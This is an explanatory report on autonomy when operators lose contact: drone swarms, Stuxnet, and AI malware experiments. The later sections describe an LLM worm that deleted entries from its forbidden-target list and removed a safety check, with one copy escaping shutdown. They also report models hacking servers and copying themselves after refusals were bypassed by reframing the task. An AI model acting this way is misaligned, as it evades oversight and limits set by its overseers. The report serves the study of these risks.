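Relays can keep drones in contact with their operators. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя* describes a test of Hivemind software in Oklahoma, based on an account from its American developer, Shield AI. A V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically and can circle for hours, climbed high and relayed radio signals between the ground station and fast Hornet strike drones. When jamming interfered with the direct signal from the ground, the V-BAT passed on updated tasks and coordinates. RUSI considers such relays critical because links that carry high-definition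 video can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres. Relays help supervision as much as command, because supervisors need video. But if all the traffic goes through one V-BAT, losing it can cut off every drone that depends on it.

Under water, contact is usually poor even without enemy interference. Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, so submerged vehicles usually communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. An order to a vehicle 3 kilometres away takes two seconds to arrive, and the confirmation takes another two. Sound also carries far less data than radio, too little for ordinary live video. A vehicle can surface to use radio, but this interrupts its work and may reveal its position.

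There is therefore a strong reason to design underwater teams that need few orders. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes studies in which one operator gives general guidance to a supervisory program, which sets tasks and assigns roles across a team of underwater vehicles. If the program runs on a ship, each new assignment has to cross the slow link. The team can reorganise quickly if the program runs on one of the vehicles, but the people on the ship may learn of the change only afterwards.

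Lost-link behaviour is what a machine is set to do when its command channel fails, such as hover, land, return to its starting point, or continue its task. RUSI notes that making a group of drones change route or return to the operator when they meet jamming is not technically difficult. ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, relays a Chinese claim about drones that can keep working on their own after losing contact with their operator. Hivemind also fits this description, since it acts on its sensors, its stored mission and the behaviour of nearby aircraft without waiting for an operator's command. No setting is safe in every situation, because a hovering drone eventually runs out of power and one that returns home may lead an enemy to its operator.

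If the link in the Maryland test had been cut before the operator chose the five points, the drones would have had nothing to attack. After the operator pressed the button, the drones no longer needed the link, so cutting it then would not have saved the tank and would have prevented anyone from calling off the attack.

A swarm can also lose only some of its links. Suppose a hill or a jammer splits twenty drones into two groups of ten, and only one group can still reach the operator. Under a rule like the one in Nemyx, where another drone takes over when one is lost, each group might treat the other as lost and take over its targets. Two drones would then attack the same truck, which is wasteful but may do little further harm. The danger is greater if the operator sends an order to stop. Only ten drones would receive it, and the other ten might take over the targets of those that turned back.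 This is an inference from the rule, not a reported failure. A designer could reduce the risk by making drones wait for the operator before they take over a target, but the swarm would then recover more slowly from real losses, and quick recovery is one of the main reasons to use a swarm.

### Targets chosen by people and by machines

In terminal guidance, software on board a drone flies the last stretch of its attack. A person first marks the target in the video, and the software then finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it. Meier says in *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive* (McElroy, 2026) that a human operator still chooses the target, but that if a jammer disrupts the video signal, the drone "still hits the target, whereas a human pilot would lose the target".

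The Pentagon now buys drones with this function. It has ordered 14,000 drones from the Californian company Neros, whose winning entry in a recent competition can fly itself to "an operator-selected target", according to the company's statement in Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). Even a single drone with one operator can use this function.

Terminal guidance keeps the drone on the object a person chose, but the reasons for that choice can stop applying before impact. If a school bus stops next to the chosen truck, the software may keep tracking the truck perfectly. The risk grows with the time between choice and impact. At the speed assumed for the Maryland drones, an attack from 5 kilometres away would take more than four minutes, long enough for a bus to arrive.

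When a machine selects the target, no person has judged that particular object. People may have set the type of target and the area, as they did for the Swedish drone that Amir describes, but software decided which object matched. SlashGear reports that Chinese state television showed a similar task in its Atlas footage. The operators placed three similar-looking vehicles in a strike zone, and Atlas supposedly identified the command vehicle and attacked it. Viewers cannot tell whether the system distinguished the vehicles itself or whether its operators had specified the target beforehand.

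Many systems fall between these cases. Software can find and propose a target, which a person then approves or rejects. Meier told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion's technology had made hundreds of strikes in Ukraine using automatic target recognition. He added that for now a human commander always checks a target found and chosen by AI before allowing a strike, although the technology can already carry out the whole process without a person. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces said he could not comment, so both statements come only from the company's chief executive.

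In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials in June 2026, drones from several companies had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some proposed attacks on white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian and outside the permitted area, and human commanders rejected the proposals. According to InternetUA's retelling, a defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert.

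A fixed limit on the permitted area would have blocked these proposals but would not have helped with a civilian pickup inside it. The commanders succeeded, but they had a working link, presumably expected mistakes and were taking part in a trial designed to test this distinction. Without a link, drones allowed to act alone would have had to rely on the same software that proposed the pickups.

The official described commanders as "on the loop" because the drones could find and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirmed the choice. If the drones cannot attack until a commander confirms the target, the commander is "in the loop" by the usual definition.

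Software may also redistribute targets after people have approved them. In the Oklahoma trial, Hivemind recalculated routes and reassigned targets between drones in flight without human intervention. If a person has approved five targets for five drones, it often matters little which drone attacks which target. It can matter if the drones carry different warheads, or if a replacement arrives twenty minutes later than the original would have, because the attack then differs from the one the person approved.

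### What has flown, and who reports it

Only some of the drone numbers in company and government announcements refer to drones that flew together. Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that Auterion has demonstrated at least 20 drones in one swarm, at an American military exercise in the Pacific. The "hundreds" in the title is Meier's description of what the design could support. The figure of 96 drones for Atlas is also a claimed capacity, and SlashGear stresses that nobody has independently verified any of the system's abilities. ITC.ua puts the upper limit for an earlier Chinese system, Swarm I, at 200 drones, citing Tom's Hardware, which cited the South China Morning Post.

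The table lists the main systems. "None known" means that no outside body has published a check of the result.

| System | Drones flown | Who chose the targets | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika, Ukraine | Not stated; small-scale combat use | Operator | None known; one soldier who uses it praises it in The Straits Times |
| Swarmer, Ukraine | 3 in combat, up to 25 in tests | Operator, with the help of a scout drone | None known; the figure of 25 comes from the company |
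| V2U, Russia | Not stated | Unclear; wing colour sets the order of attack | None known |
| Atlas, China | Not stated; up to 96 claimed | Software, from three vehicles | None, according to SlashGear |
| Swarm I, China | Not stated; up to 200 claimed | Unclear | None known |
| Auterion, Maryland | 5 | Operator | A Bloomberg journalist watched |
| Auterion, Florida | 3 | Operator | Members of the US forces watched, and the Pentagon released a video |
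| Hivemind, Oklahoma | Not stated | Unclear; software moved targets between drones | None known; the account comes from Shield AI |

A journalist or soldier who watches a test can confirm that five drones hit a tank, but cannot easily tell how often the same test failed beforehand or how the drones would perform if the target moved behind trees. The Maryland and Florida tests are therefore good evidence that these systems can work, but not of how reliably they work.

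Auterion has demonstrated larger groups than those in these two tests. In Munich, eight small attack drones and two fixed-wing aircraft, from three manufacturers, flew as one swarm guided by human operators (DroneXL, 2025). Auterion has also flown two swarms of 11 drones at the same time, InternetUA reports. The company described the Florida test as the world's first of a lethal swarm of small drones under one operator, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, but Swarmer had reportedly done something very similar in combat four months earlier.

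Drones can also fly in large numbers without coordinating. RUSI points out that the Chinese drone light shows that inspired some visions of future swarms are entirely pre-programmed. Each drone can follow its own timed route without any information about the others. Such a show shouldn't be counted as a swarm, nor should the person who starts it be treated as its supervisor.

### How far combat lags behind

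The combat evidence from Ukraine is modest. In Swarmer's system, a single operator controls one scout drone and two bombers. The operator uses the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attack automatically. The system reportedly first succeeded in September 2025. Pasika, made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. A soldier with the call sign Samosud told The Straits Times that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop.

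RUSI wrote in July 2026 that live-fire trials had demonstrated swarms to an extent, but that nobody had used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. It prefers to call current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", meaning that one person runs several machines that have little collective intelligence. The Straits Times had suggested in March that Nemyx's ability to reassign targets might already be in use in Ukraine. Bloomberg later contradicted this, reporting that drones with Auterion's technology acted autonomously there, but one at a time.

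Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in 2025 sent 117 partially autonomous drones against Russian strategic bombers, an attack RUSI calls "swarm-like". In March 2026, Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones over a narrow front. The Straits Times says swarms may have played a role, but a few hundred operators flying one drone each could produce a similar attack. The claim that Israel used the first combat swarm in Gaza in 2021 is also hard to assess because it is unclear how those drones communicated.

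By these accounts, the largest combat team whose size has been reported has three drones. Swarmer says it has tested 25 and Auterion at least 20, roughly seven to eight times as many. The gap is much wider if one counts the Chinese claims or the exercises with unarmed robots in the American OFFSET programme. This comparison is rough, because armies have reasons to keep successful systems secret and companies have reasons to publicise theirs.

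Several obstacles explain the delay. Someone at another company in the Swarm Forge trials told Bloomberg that radio links can be hard to set up properly, and a defence official said that it is still hard to fit enough computing power for AI on combat drones. The Pentagon had found no single company that could do everything it needed, and hoped to combine several. In Ukraine, a company called The Fourth Law aims for vast numbers of drones that can complete a mission with minimal supervision, but still lists target identification, navigation without satellites and autonomous landing among its next challenges.

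The lag could shrink quickly because some of the hardware is already in place. Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of computers that can run Nemyx, and Janes, the defence publisher, reports that thousands more planned drones will be able to use it. Meier expected swarms to fight other swarms within about 18 months of February 2026. Because he sells the software, the Ukrainian analysts' estimate of two or three years for swarms of tens of drones seems safer to rely on, though it is also only a forecast.

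Drones that can finish an attack without their operator are much further along than swarms. According to Meier, drones with Auterion's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Even if that figure is too high, people who control these weapons already routinely lose contact with them in combat. A soldier with one scout drone and two bombers can still monitor all three, but cannot call back a drone whose radio is jammed.

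## Malware that must act without commands

Much malware relies on a person to make its important decisions, so it loses most of its value when it crosses an air gap or defenders block its connection. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the remote access trojan, which lets an attacker operate someone else's computer. The trojan carries out commands automatically, but the attacker has to interpret the results, choose the next command and correct mistakes.

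Defenders can also detect malware through its command channel. Malware that downloads new code exposes itself to anyone monitoring the network's traffic, as Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) note in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*. Once defenders know which server the malware contacts, they can block the connection, take over the server's address or count the computers that connect to it.

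The *Stuxnet Dossier*, by the security company Symantec, describes how defenders monitored and disrupted Stuxnet's contact with its operators. Infected computers with an internet connection contacted one of two web addresses and sent their name, their Windows version and whether they had the Siemens software that Stuxnet was looking for. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July 2010. By late September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and was helping to warn their owners. Defenders also redirected both addresses so that the attackers could not use them to control the computers.

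On 22 August, reports of new infections from Iran stopped. Symantec thought Iran had probably blocked connections to the two addresses, not that Stuxnet had stopped spreading. Such a block would keep out the attacker's orders, but it would also hide infected computers from Symantec. Symantec's count had never included computers behind an air gap.

### How Stuxnet reached isolated machines

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. Industrial controllers, small computers without a screen or keyboard, operate the valves and motors. Engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. These computers are a weak point in an air gap because the engineers have to bring files and equipment into the plant for their work.

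McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the earliest known version of Stuxnet was circulating by November 2007. It spread only through infected project files for Siemens's programming software. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the security researcher Langner (2013) argues that someone had to install this version directly or pass on an infected file, perhaps on a USB stick. He suspects that the attackers later lost this way in, or wanted to reach equipment that other companies had installed.

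The version of Stuxnet released in 2009 could copy itself between computers. Each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones. The original infections took place between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Stuxnet then spread across local networks and on removable drives. Symantec suggests that it made the final step to its target on a removable drive, and that a contractor may have unknowingly brought it into the plant, but calls this speculation. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) describes the analysis of the early spread as plausible but says it could not be verified without Symantec's data.

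The attackers could not send orders across the air gap, but they could slowly update Stuxnet if someone carried in a newer version, because copies on the same local network could update each other. The attackers would not necessarily have known when or whether an update had arrived.

### Decisions made in advance

Because the target computers would probably have no internet connection, the attackers built everything needed for the sabotage into Stuxnet. They had to decide in advance things that an attacker with a connection could decide during the attack, such as which machines to sabotage and when to start and stop.

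The early version infected only controllers with the expected configuration. According to Langner, it then waited for a very specific combination of conditions in the plant before it closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It monitored the centrifuges and stopped before they failed in large numbers, which would have made the sabotage easy to discover. Langner concludes that the attackers probably wanted to stress the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

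During the attack, Stuxnet looped 21 seconds of normal sensor readings on the control room screens. The plant's staff were supervising the centrifuges, but their screens and alarms both relied on the falsified readings.

The later version attacked the speed of the rotors about once a month. In one attack it raised the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. In the next, it slowed the rotors to 120 and then brought them back up to speed, which took fifty minutes in all. The malware suspended the controller's normal program, so a display that relied on the controller would have continued to show the old speed. Langner says almost every publication wrongly credits this version with replaying recorded readings.

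Decisions made in advance can fail if the plant changes. The early attack was tailored so closely to Natanz that a small configuration change could have made it useless or crashed the controller's program. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, among other things. An attacker with a live connection might have noticed and adapted. The extent of the damage from Stuxnet is also unclear because, as Langner points out, there is no information on how many controllers it infected.

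### Limits on spread and lifetime

Stuxnet's developers also limited where and for how long it could spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. Stuxnet would not install itself on a computer that carried a certain marker, or on any computer after 24 June 2012.

The limit of three computers per stick was weaker than it sounds. If each newly infected computer infects one new stick, the first round adds three computers, the second adds nine, the third adds 27, and the ninth adds more than 19,000. The limit also did not slow Stuxnet's spread across local networks.

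The end date was a firmer limit, but it came three years after the first infections that Symantec traced and two years after the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda discovered Stuxnet. It also relied on each computer's clock being right. Stuxnet checked the date when it installed itself, so the limit would not by itself have removed code already on a controller.

The 12,000 Stuxnet infections that Symantec traced were spread across 1,800 network domains, far beyond the original five organisations, which Symantec attributes to those organisations' work with partners. Langner rejects the popular story that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz through a programming error. Symantec's explanation doesn't require such an error, because a worm that can enter a plant on a contractor's USB stick can also leave on one.

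The malware's developers probably could not have predicted how far each release would spread. The March 2010 version accounted for 69% of the traced infections, while an almost identical April version spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started in a department with laxer security, or that the recovered samples may not be representative.

The air gap that protected the Natanz plant also kept the attackers from watching the results of an attack, and it left them no quick way to call one off once it was under way.

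### Three meanings of "AI malware"

A language model might let malware respond to situations its authors didn't foresee, but only if it can use the model while it runs. News about "AI malware" often mixes up three different things:

- **AI-written malware** is a program that someone wrote with a model's help. The finished program contains no model. It can run behind an air gap, but with fixed rules like Stuxnet's.
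- **Malware that calls a model** sends questions to a model on another computer, usually over the internet, and acts on the answers. It may not need a human operator, but it still needs a connection.
- **Malware that carries its model** has the model on the infected computer and can consult it without a connection.

Malware must carry its own AI model to make AI decisions on an air-gapped computer that has none. If the victim has already installed a model, the malware might be able to use that instead. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) built a small demonstration that did this without any outside service. However, the attacker cannot choose which model is installed, and many isolated computers presumably have none.

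### What a model adds and what it costs

Changes to how the centrifuges were grouped threatened Stuxnet's early version. In principle, a model could have helped by reading files on the infected computer, working out the new groups, and choosing another action. A fixed program can do this only for changes its authors anticipated.

However, the action the model chooses would be untested. Symantec believes Stuxnet's creators needed a copy of the plant's control equipment to test their code, and estimates that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months. A model that chooses its actions inside the plant has no such copy. If it closes the wrong valve, it may achieve nothing or alert the staff, and the attacker cannot step in to correct it.

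Carrying a model also makes malware much bigger. A model's size is roughly its number of parameters (the values set during training) multiplied by the storage each one takes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 0.75 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each. Running the model uses memory and processor time, which can slow the computer or set off an alert.

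Mistakes add up over a long attack. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it will complete a twenty-step task only about 12% of the time. A model working alone therefore needs to notice when a step fails and try something else, as a human attacker can.

### What the experiments tested

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could run a ransomware attack without human help. Ransomware typically locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. The program carried instructions in plain English, from which a model wrote new code during each attack. The two models took up 14 and 65 gigabytes, so they ran on a separate server with two powerful graphics processors. The program reached them over a local network, and the researchers assumed that a real attack would have an internet connection. Because the malware had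 to call a model on another machine, it could not have worked on its own behind an air gap.

The researchers prepared thirty sets of files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and a small computer set up as an industrial controller. The program found about 98% of the planted files. Its code for encrypting files ran successfully in 85% of attempts, and its code for destroying them in 95%. The smaller model's encryption matched the specified method in only one of the eight cases where it worked.

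The models identified 78% and 83% of the sensitive files on the personal computer but only 38% and 48% on the industrial controller. Raz and colleagues suggest that the models had less knowledge of this kind of equipment, where a file can be vital to the machine without containing anything private. A model may therefore struggle to interpret an unfamiliar plant for an attacker. The larger model also often refused to read out private files, and a refusal is harder to get around when no attacker is there to rephrase the request.

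In August 2026, You and colleagues tested whether a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, could examine a system, choose an action and respond to the result without help from a person or an online service. The model ran on the attacker's side of a laboratory network without internet access and sent commands over that network to a deliberately vulnerable practice computer. The researchers built no malware and put no model on the target.

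The model succeeded in 6 of 55 tasks, or 10.9%. Each task was to gain verified control through one of the target's services, and the model succeeded with the same two services in all three runs. For both services, the scan results pointed to an obvious action. When the model had to work out what to do, it often invented commands or misread the output. After a failure, it frequently tried the same thing again in slightly different words.

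The model may have contributed little even to the six successes. Separate software had ranked the services for it, and You and colleagues did not test whether that software could have succeeded without the model by using simple rules. The practice computer has also been a standard teaching tool since 2010, so the model's training data may have included published solutions.

In October 2026, Hortea and colleagues studied models small enough that malware could plausibly carry them. They described malware that works in complete isolation but did not build it. Instead, they tested whether seven models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, could write code to list the files on a computer and to create a backdoor through which an attacker could return. The models needed no online service, but they ran on a server with a powerful graphics processor, not on the sort of computer that malware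 would usually infect.

No model with fewer than 300 million parameters produced working code for a plain request. Given five tries, the largest model wrote Python code that correctly listed files at least once 72% of the time, but produced a working backdoor only 5% of the time. When the researchers broke each task into detailed steps and added examples, its score rose to 100% on both. The same steps without examples lowered the file-listing score of a model a third as large from 81% to 20%.

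The perfect scores show only that the model could turn steps into code, because a person had already worked out the steps. Malware built this way would vary its code from one computer to the next, which could help it avoid detection, but people would still make its main decisions in advance, as they did for Stuxnet.

Allowing five tries also helps more with some tasks than with others. Malware can run a file-listing program to check whether it works, but it has no safe way to check whether closing a particular valve will cause the intended damage, because it would have to close the valve to find out.

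| Experiment | Where the model ran | Connection used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz and colleagues | Separate server | Local network to the model | Encryption code ran in 85% of attempts; up to 48% of sensitive files identified on the controller |
| Oesch and colleagues | Victim's computer, where it was already installed | No outside service | One working demonstration, with no success rate |
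| You and colleagues | Attacker's side | Local network to the target, no internet | 6 of 55 tasks |
| Hortea and colleagues | Research server | No outside service | 0% for the smallest models; up to 100% within five tries for the largest, given detailed steps |

None of these experiments tested whether malware with its own model could complete an attack by itself on an air-gapped computer. They show separately that a model can direct an attack from a large server, that a small model can work without the internet, and that a very small one can write simple malicious code from detailed instructions. An attacker would need to combine these abilities on one ordinary computer, and the model would have to recover from errors much better than You and colleagues observed.

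### Whether anyone has found such malware in use

As of October 2026, no malware with a built-in model appears to have been used in real attacks. The incidents that You et al. reviewed in August 2026 all relied on very large models or outside services. Google had reported several families of malware that call a model while they run, including PROMPTSTEAL, which a state-backed group had used in real operations. Anthropic had disclosed a spying campaign in which an AI agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. An air gap would have cut both off from the models they depended on. In October, Hortea et al. still described malware with a built-in model as a future threat and considered even their own small models too demanding for widespread use.

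The closest case was PromptLock, ransomware that the security company ESET reported in 2025. It used an open-weight model on a server that someone could run themselves. You et al. say it was later traced to an academic project, and cite the *Ransomware 3.0* paper.

Such malware could exist without anyone having reported it. In 2007, someone uploaded a sample of the early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, but no antivirus company understood it at the time, according to Langner. The later version had existed for at least a year when VirusBlokAda found it, and by then it had spread well beyond Iran. Outsiders would be even less likely to notice malware that stayed inside one isolated plant. But a model that takes up gigabytes and keeps the processor busy is harder to hide than Stuxnet was, at least from someone who inspects the isolated computer.

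## Malware that spreads by its own reasoning

A classic worm carries a fixed set of attacks that its author chose before releasing it, so it cannot break into a computer that is protected against all of them. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It spread through a known flaw in Windows. A patch had been available for months, and the attack did not work on computers that had it.

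The worm that Guan and colleagues built works out a separate attack for each machine. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team at the University of Toronto, explains in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that defenders would have to anticipate every weakness a device might have. Some of these weaknesses, such as a password reused across several services, are not software bugs, so no patch exists for them.

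### Fifteen releases on a test network

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. The network included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small devices such as a printer and a camera. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others, and nobody gave it instructions after the launch. All its decisions came from one open-weight model, published in 2025 and used without extra training. The model fits on a single high-end graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

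Models of this size had done poorly in earlier hacking tests, so Guan and colleagues compensated with the software around the model. This software divides an attack into phases, such as finding machines, getting in and installing a copy, and gives the model one narrow question at a time. One request produces a plan, and another compares the plan with earlier failed attempts. After several failures in a row, the software switches to another idea or machine. It also supplies technical facts that a small model lacks. The researchers conclude that the quality of such software limits these attacks more than the model's ability does.

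On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took over 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). Its copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure, but 73.8% is the number of machines taken over divided by the number of vulnerabilities identified.

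Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April or May 2026, after the model's training ended. The software gave the model published information about these flaws, and the worm took over the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The author of a classic worm would have to release a new version to exploit a new flaw.

### How weak attempts add up

Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate for a single attempt to take over a machine. However, their results for the individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The difference probably comes from weighting. Averaging the success rates of the 33 machines gives about 45%, but this counts a machine that the worm attacked 64 times the same as one it attacked 15 times. The 34% figure is a better guide to how often an attempt worked.

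In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique but made a mistake carrying it out, such as misplacing a quotation mark in its code. A language model's output varies between attempts, so a later attempt may avoid the mistake. If each attempt independently had a 34% chance of success, the worm would succeed within three attempts 71% of the time and within six attempts 92% of the time.

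The actual chance of success per attempt varied widely between machines. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on the easiest machine but in only one of 54 on the hardest. At a 2% chance per attempt, six attempts would give only about an 11% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts therefore explain how the worm took over machines of medium difficulty, but they did little against the hardest ones, most of which it failed to take over in the full seven days.

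The worm can spread even if most of its attempts fail. After taking over a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time, and about 30% of all attempts led to a new copy. At that rate, a copy needs three or four attempts, on average, to produce another. The number of copies will grow if each one can make more attempts than that before someone removes it or it runs out of targets. Failed attempts cost the attacker almost no money because the worm runs on its victims' processors.

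### Copies that coordinate without a controller

The copies divide their work much as the drones in a swarm do. Each copy reserves a machine before attacking it, so that no two copies attack the same machine at once. Each new copy receives a list of the remaining targets, and copies skip machines the worm has already taken over. They also share any passwords they find, so a password from one machine may open another moments later.

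Most of the 33 machines had no graphics processor, so they could not run the model. Copies of the worm on these machines send their questions to copies on machines that have one. If a machine with a graphics processor stops responding, the questions go to another. Guan and colleagues conclude that switching off one machine, or even several, cannot stop the worm, because the surviving copies will share the work and can reinfect cleaned machines.

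The 15 main runs did not test this design. The researchers had 30 graphics processors for all the runs, so they kept them in a shared pool outside the test network. Each copy of the worm sent its queries to the copy that had created it, which passed them back along the chain to the first machine, the only one connected to the pool. Switching off that machine would presumably have left every other copy without a model, so the main runs had a central point of failure.

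Even in the intended design, a copy of the malware without its own graphics processor needs a connection to a machine that has one. Behind an air gap, it could continue only if it found such a machine there.

### Logs that the worm could change

A program's log, its record of what it has done, is usually the easiest way to supervise it. The researchers could not rely on the worm's logs, because copies sometimes rewrote their own code. The code listed machines that the worm was not supposed to attack, and several times the worm deleted its next target from the list. At other times, a new copy failed to start because of a faulty safety check, and the copy that had created it removed the check and tried again. The researchers had not prompted either behaviour. Controls outside the worm's reach kept it on the test network.

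A program that can edit these parts of its code can also edit the part that writes its log. Guan and colleagues do not describe any falsified logs, but they checked the logs against the machines. After each run, a separate script logged in to every machine and looked for running copies of the worm and other traces of an attack. A second probe tested whether the worm had access to the machine and with what privileges. The published results include only what both the logs and these checks supported.

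Anyone trying to supervise such a worm would face the same problem and would have to inspect the machines one by one instead of relying on a central log.

Self-editing also weakens limits that an author sets in advance. Stuxnet had a built-in end date, and its copies had no model that could remove that date. In a worm like the one from Toronto, the model could delete an end date or a list of forbidden targets when it blocked an attack, and later copies might inherit the change.

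### What the test network left out

Every machine on the test network had at least one weakness that the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus or other defence software. Every machine could connect to every other, whereas many companies divide their networks into separate parts. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive, told TechTarget that security tools, inconsistent set-ups and old systems would make it harder for the worm to spread on a real company network.

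The first condition could have a large effect. If only one machine in ten had a weakness of this kind and the worm couldn't tell which, about 3% of its attempts would produce a new copy instead of 30%. Each copy would then need more than thirty attempts, on average, to produce another. A worm that could quickly recognise hopeless targets would do better. The share of the test network that the worm took over is therefore a poor guide to how much of a real network it would take over.

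The researchers tested separately whether the worm could install the model on a new machine. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%) on the five machines set aside for graphics processors. The worm started with full administrator access, so this figure doesn't reflect the difficulty of breaking in. Copying the worm without a local model worked in 30 of 32 attempts. A worm that had to install its model on every new machine would therefore spread less reliably than the one in the main runs, and only to machines with powerful processors.

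Some of the worm's weaknesses were deliberate. Guan and colleagues gave it no means of hiding and used a fairly small model. A criminal group might avoid both limits. The experiment shows that a worm can keep spreading by working out its own attacks, at least across a poorly defended network, but not how well it would do against defenders who were looking for it.

### Models that copy themselves

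Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) tested the step that the Toronto team's main runs left out. In each run, an AI agent had to break into a server that had one simple flaw, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer questions.

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Outside users have no access to the parameters of Claude and GPT models, so those models copied a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters instead. The Claude and GPT results are therefore useful evidence of skill at installing another model, but not of self-replication.

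The table lists the share of runs that produced a working copy. The middle column leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Working copies, without refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
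| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |

Refusals made a large difference for some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs. But refusals are a weak safeguard, because they were inconsistent and Palisade could get around them by describing the task as a hacking exercise or a safety test. An attacker can also remove the training that makes an open-weight model refuse.

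The success rate of Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, mostly because they became better at installing and repairing software, which developers also want models to do in ordinary work. Opus 4 already gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it then usually failed to transfer the model's enormous files or start the model on the new machine. Opus 4.5 also gained control every time and usually transferred the files, but only six of its copies answered questions.

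The difference between the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models could be due to chance, because each was run only a few dozen times. The 27-billion-parameter model's results are more striking, because it runs on a single graphics processor and matched GPT-5.4 when refusals are excluded.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. An agent on a machine in Canada, given a single set of instructions, broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Each server had a different flaw, and the sequence took less than three hours without human help. The researchers then stopped the test, with the last copy ready to attack again.

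This chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but one chain isn't enough to measure how reliable it is. In separate tests with the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, without refusals. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A worm with many copies and repeated attempts, like the one from Toronto, is much less likely to stop spreading after a few failures.

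The targets were also easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and its web application stored the login details the agent needed. Each agent already had a target with enough processing power and storage for the model. On the open internet, an agent would have to find such a server first, which Palisade considers the most likely bottleneck.

### Smaller models on cheaper devices

In October 2026, Anthropic published research on whether small models could spread between household devices. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), William Zhou and Daniel Freeman used 15 cheap Android television boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. They tested whether a model could set up a working AI system on an unfamiliar device, not whether it could break in. GLM-5.2 completed the full copying process on all eight test devices in four of five runs. Weaker models completed only some of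 the stages.

In another test, each copy left notes for its successors on what had worked and what had failed. The success rate of one model with 9 billion parameters rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. The notes could make supervision harder, because copies that act on different notes may behave differently. An operator who had examined the first copy carefully might not know what its successors would do.

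These results are more tentative than the other two sets. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers said their estimate of how far such a worm could spread was rough, and that they expected each copy to take days to make another. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the work matched similar recent findings but that nobody had independently verified it.

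### Calling the copies back

Neither the Toronto team nor Palisade reports testing an order that would recall every copy. The closest thing to such a test happened by accident in one of the Toronto runs. The researchers had left a file of administrator passwords in the worm's code, and the worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread quickly. After 80 hours, the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of copying.

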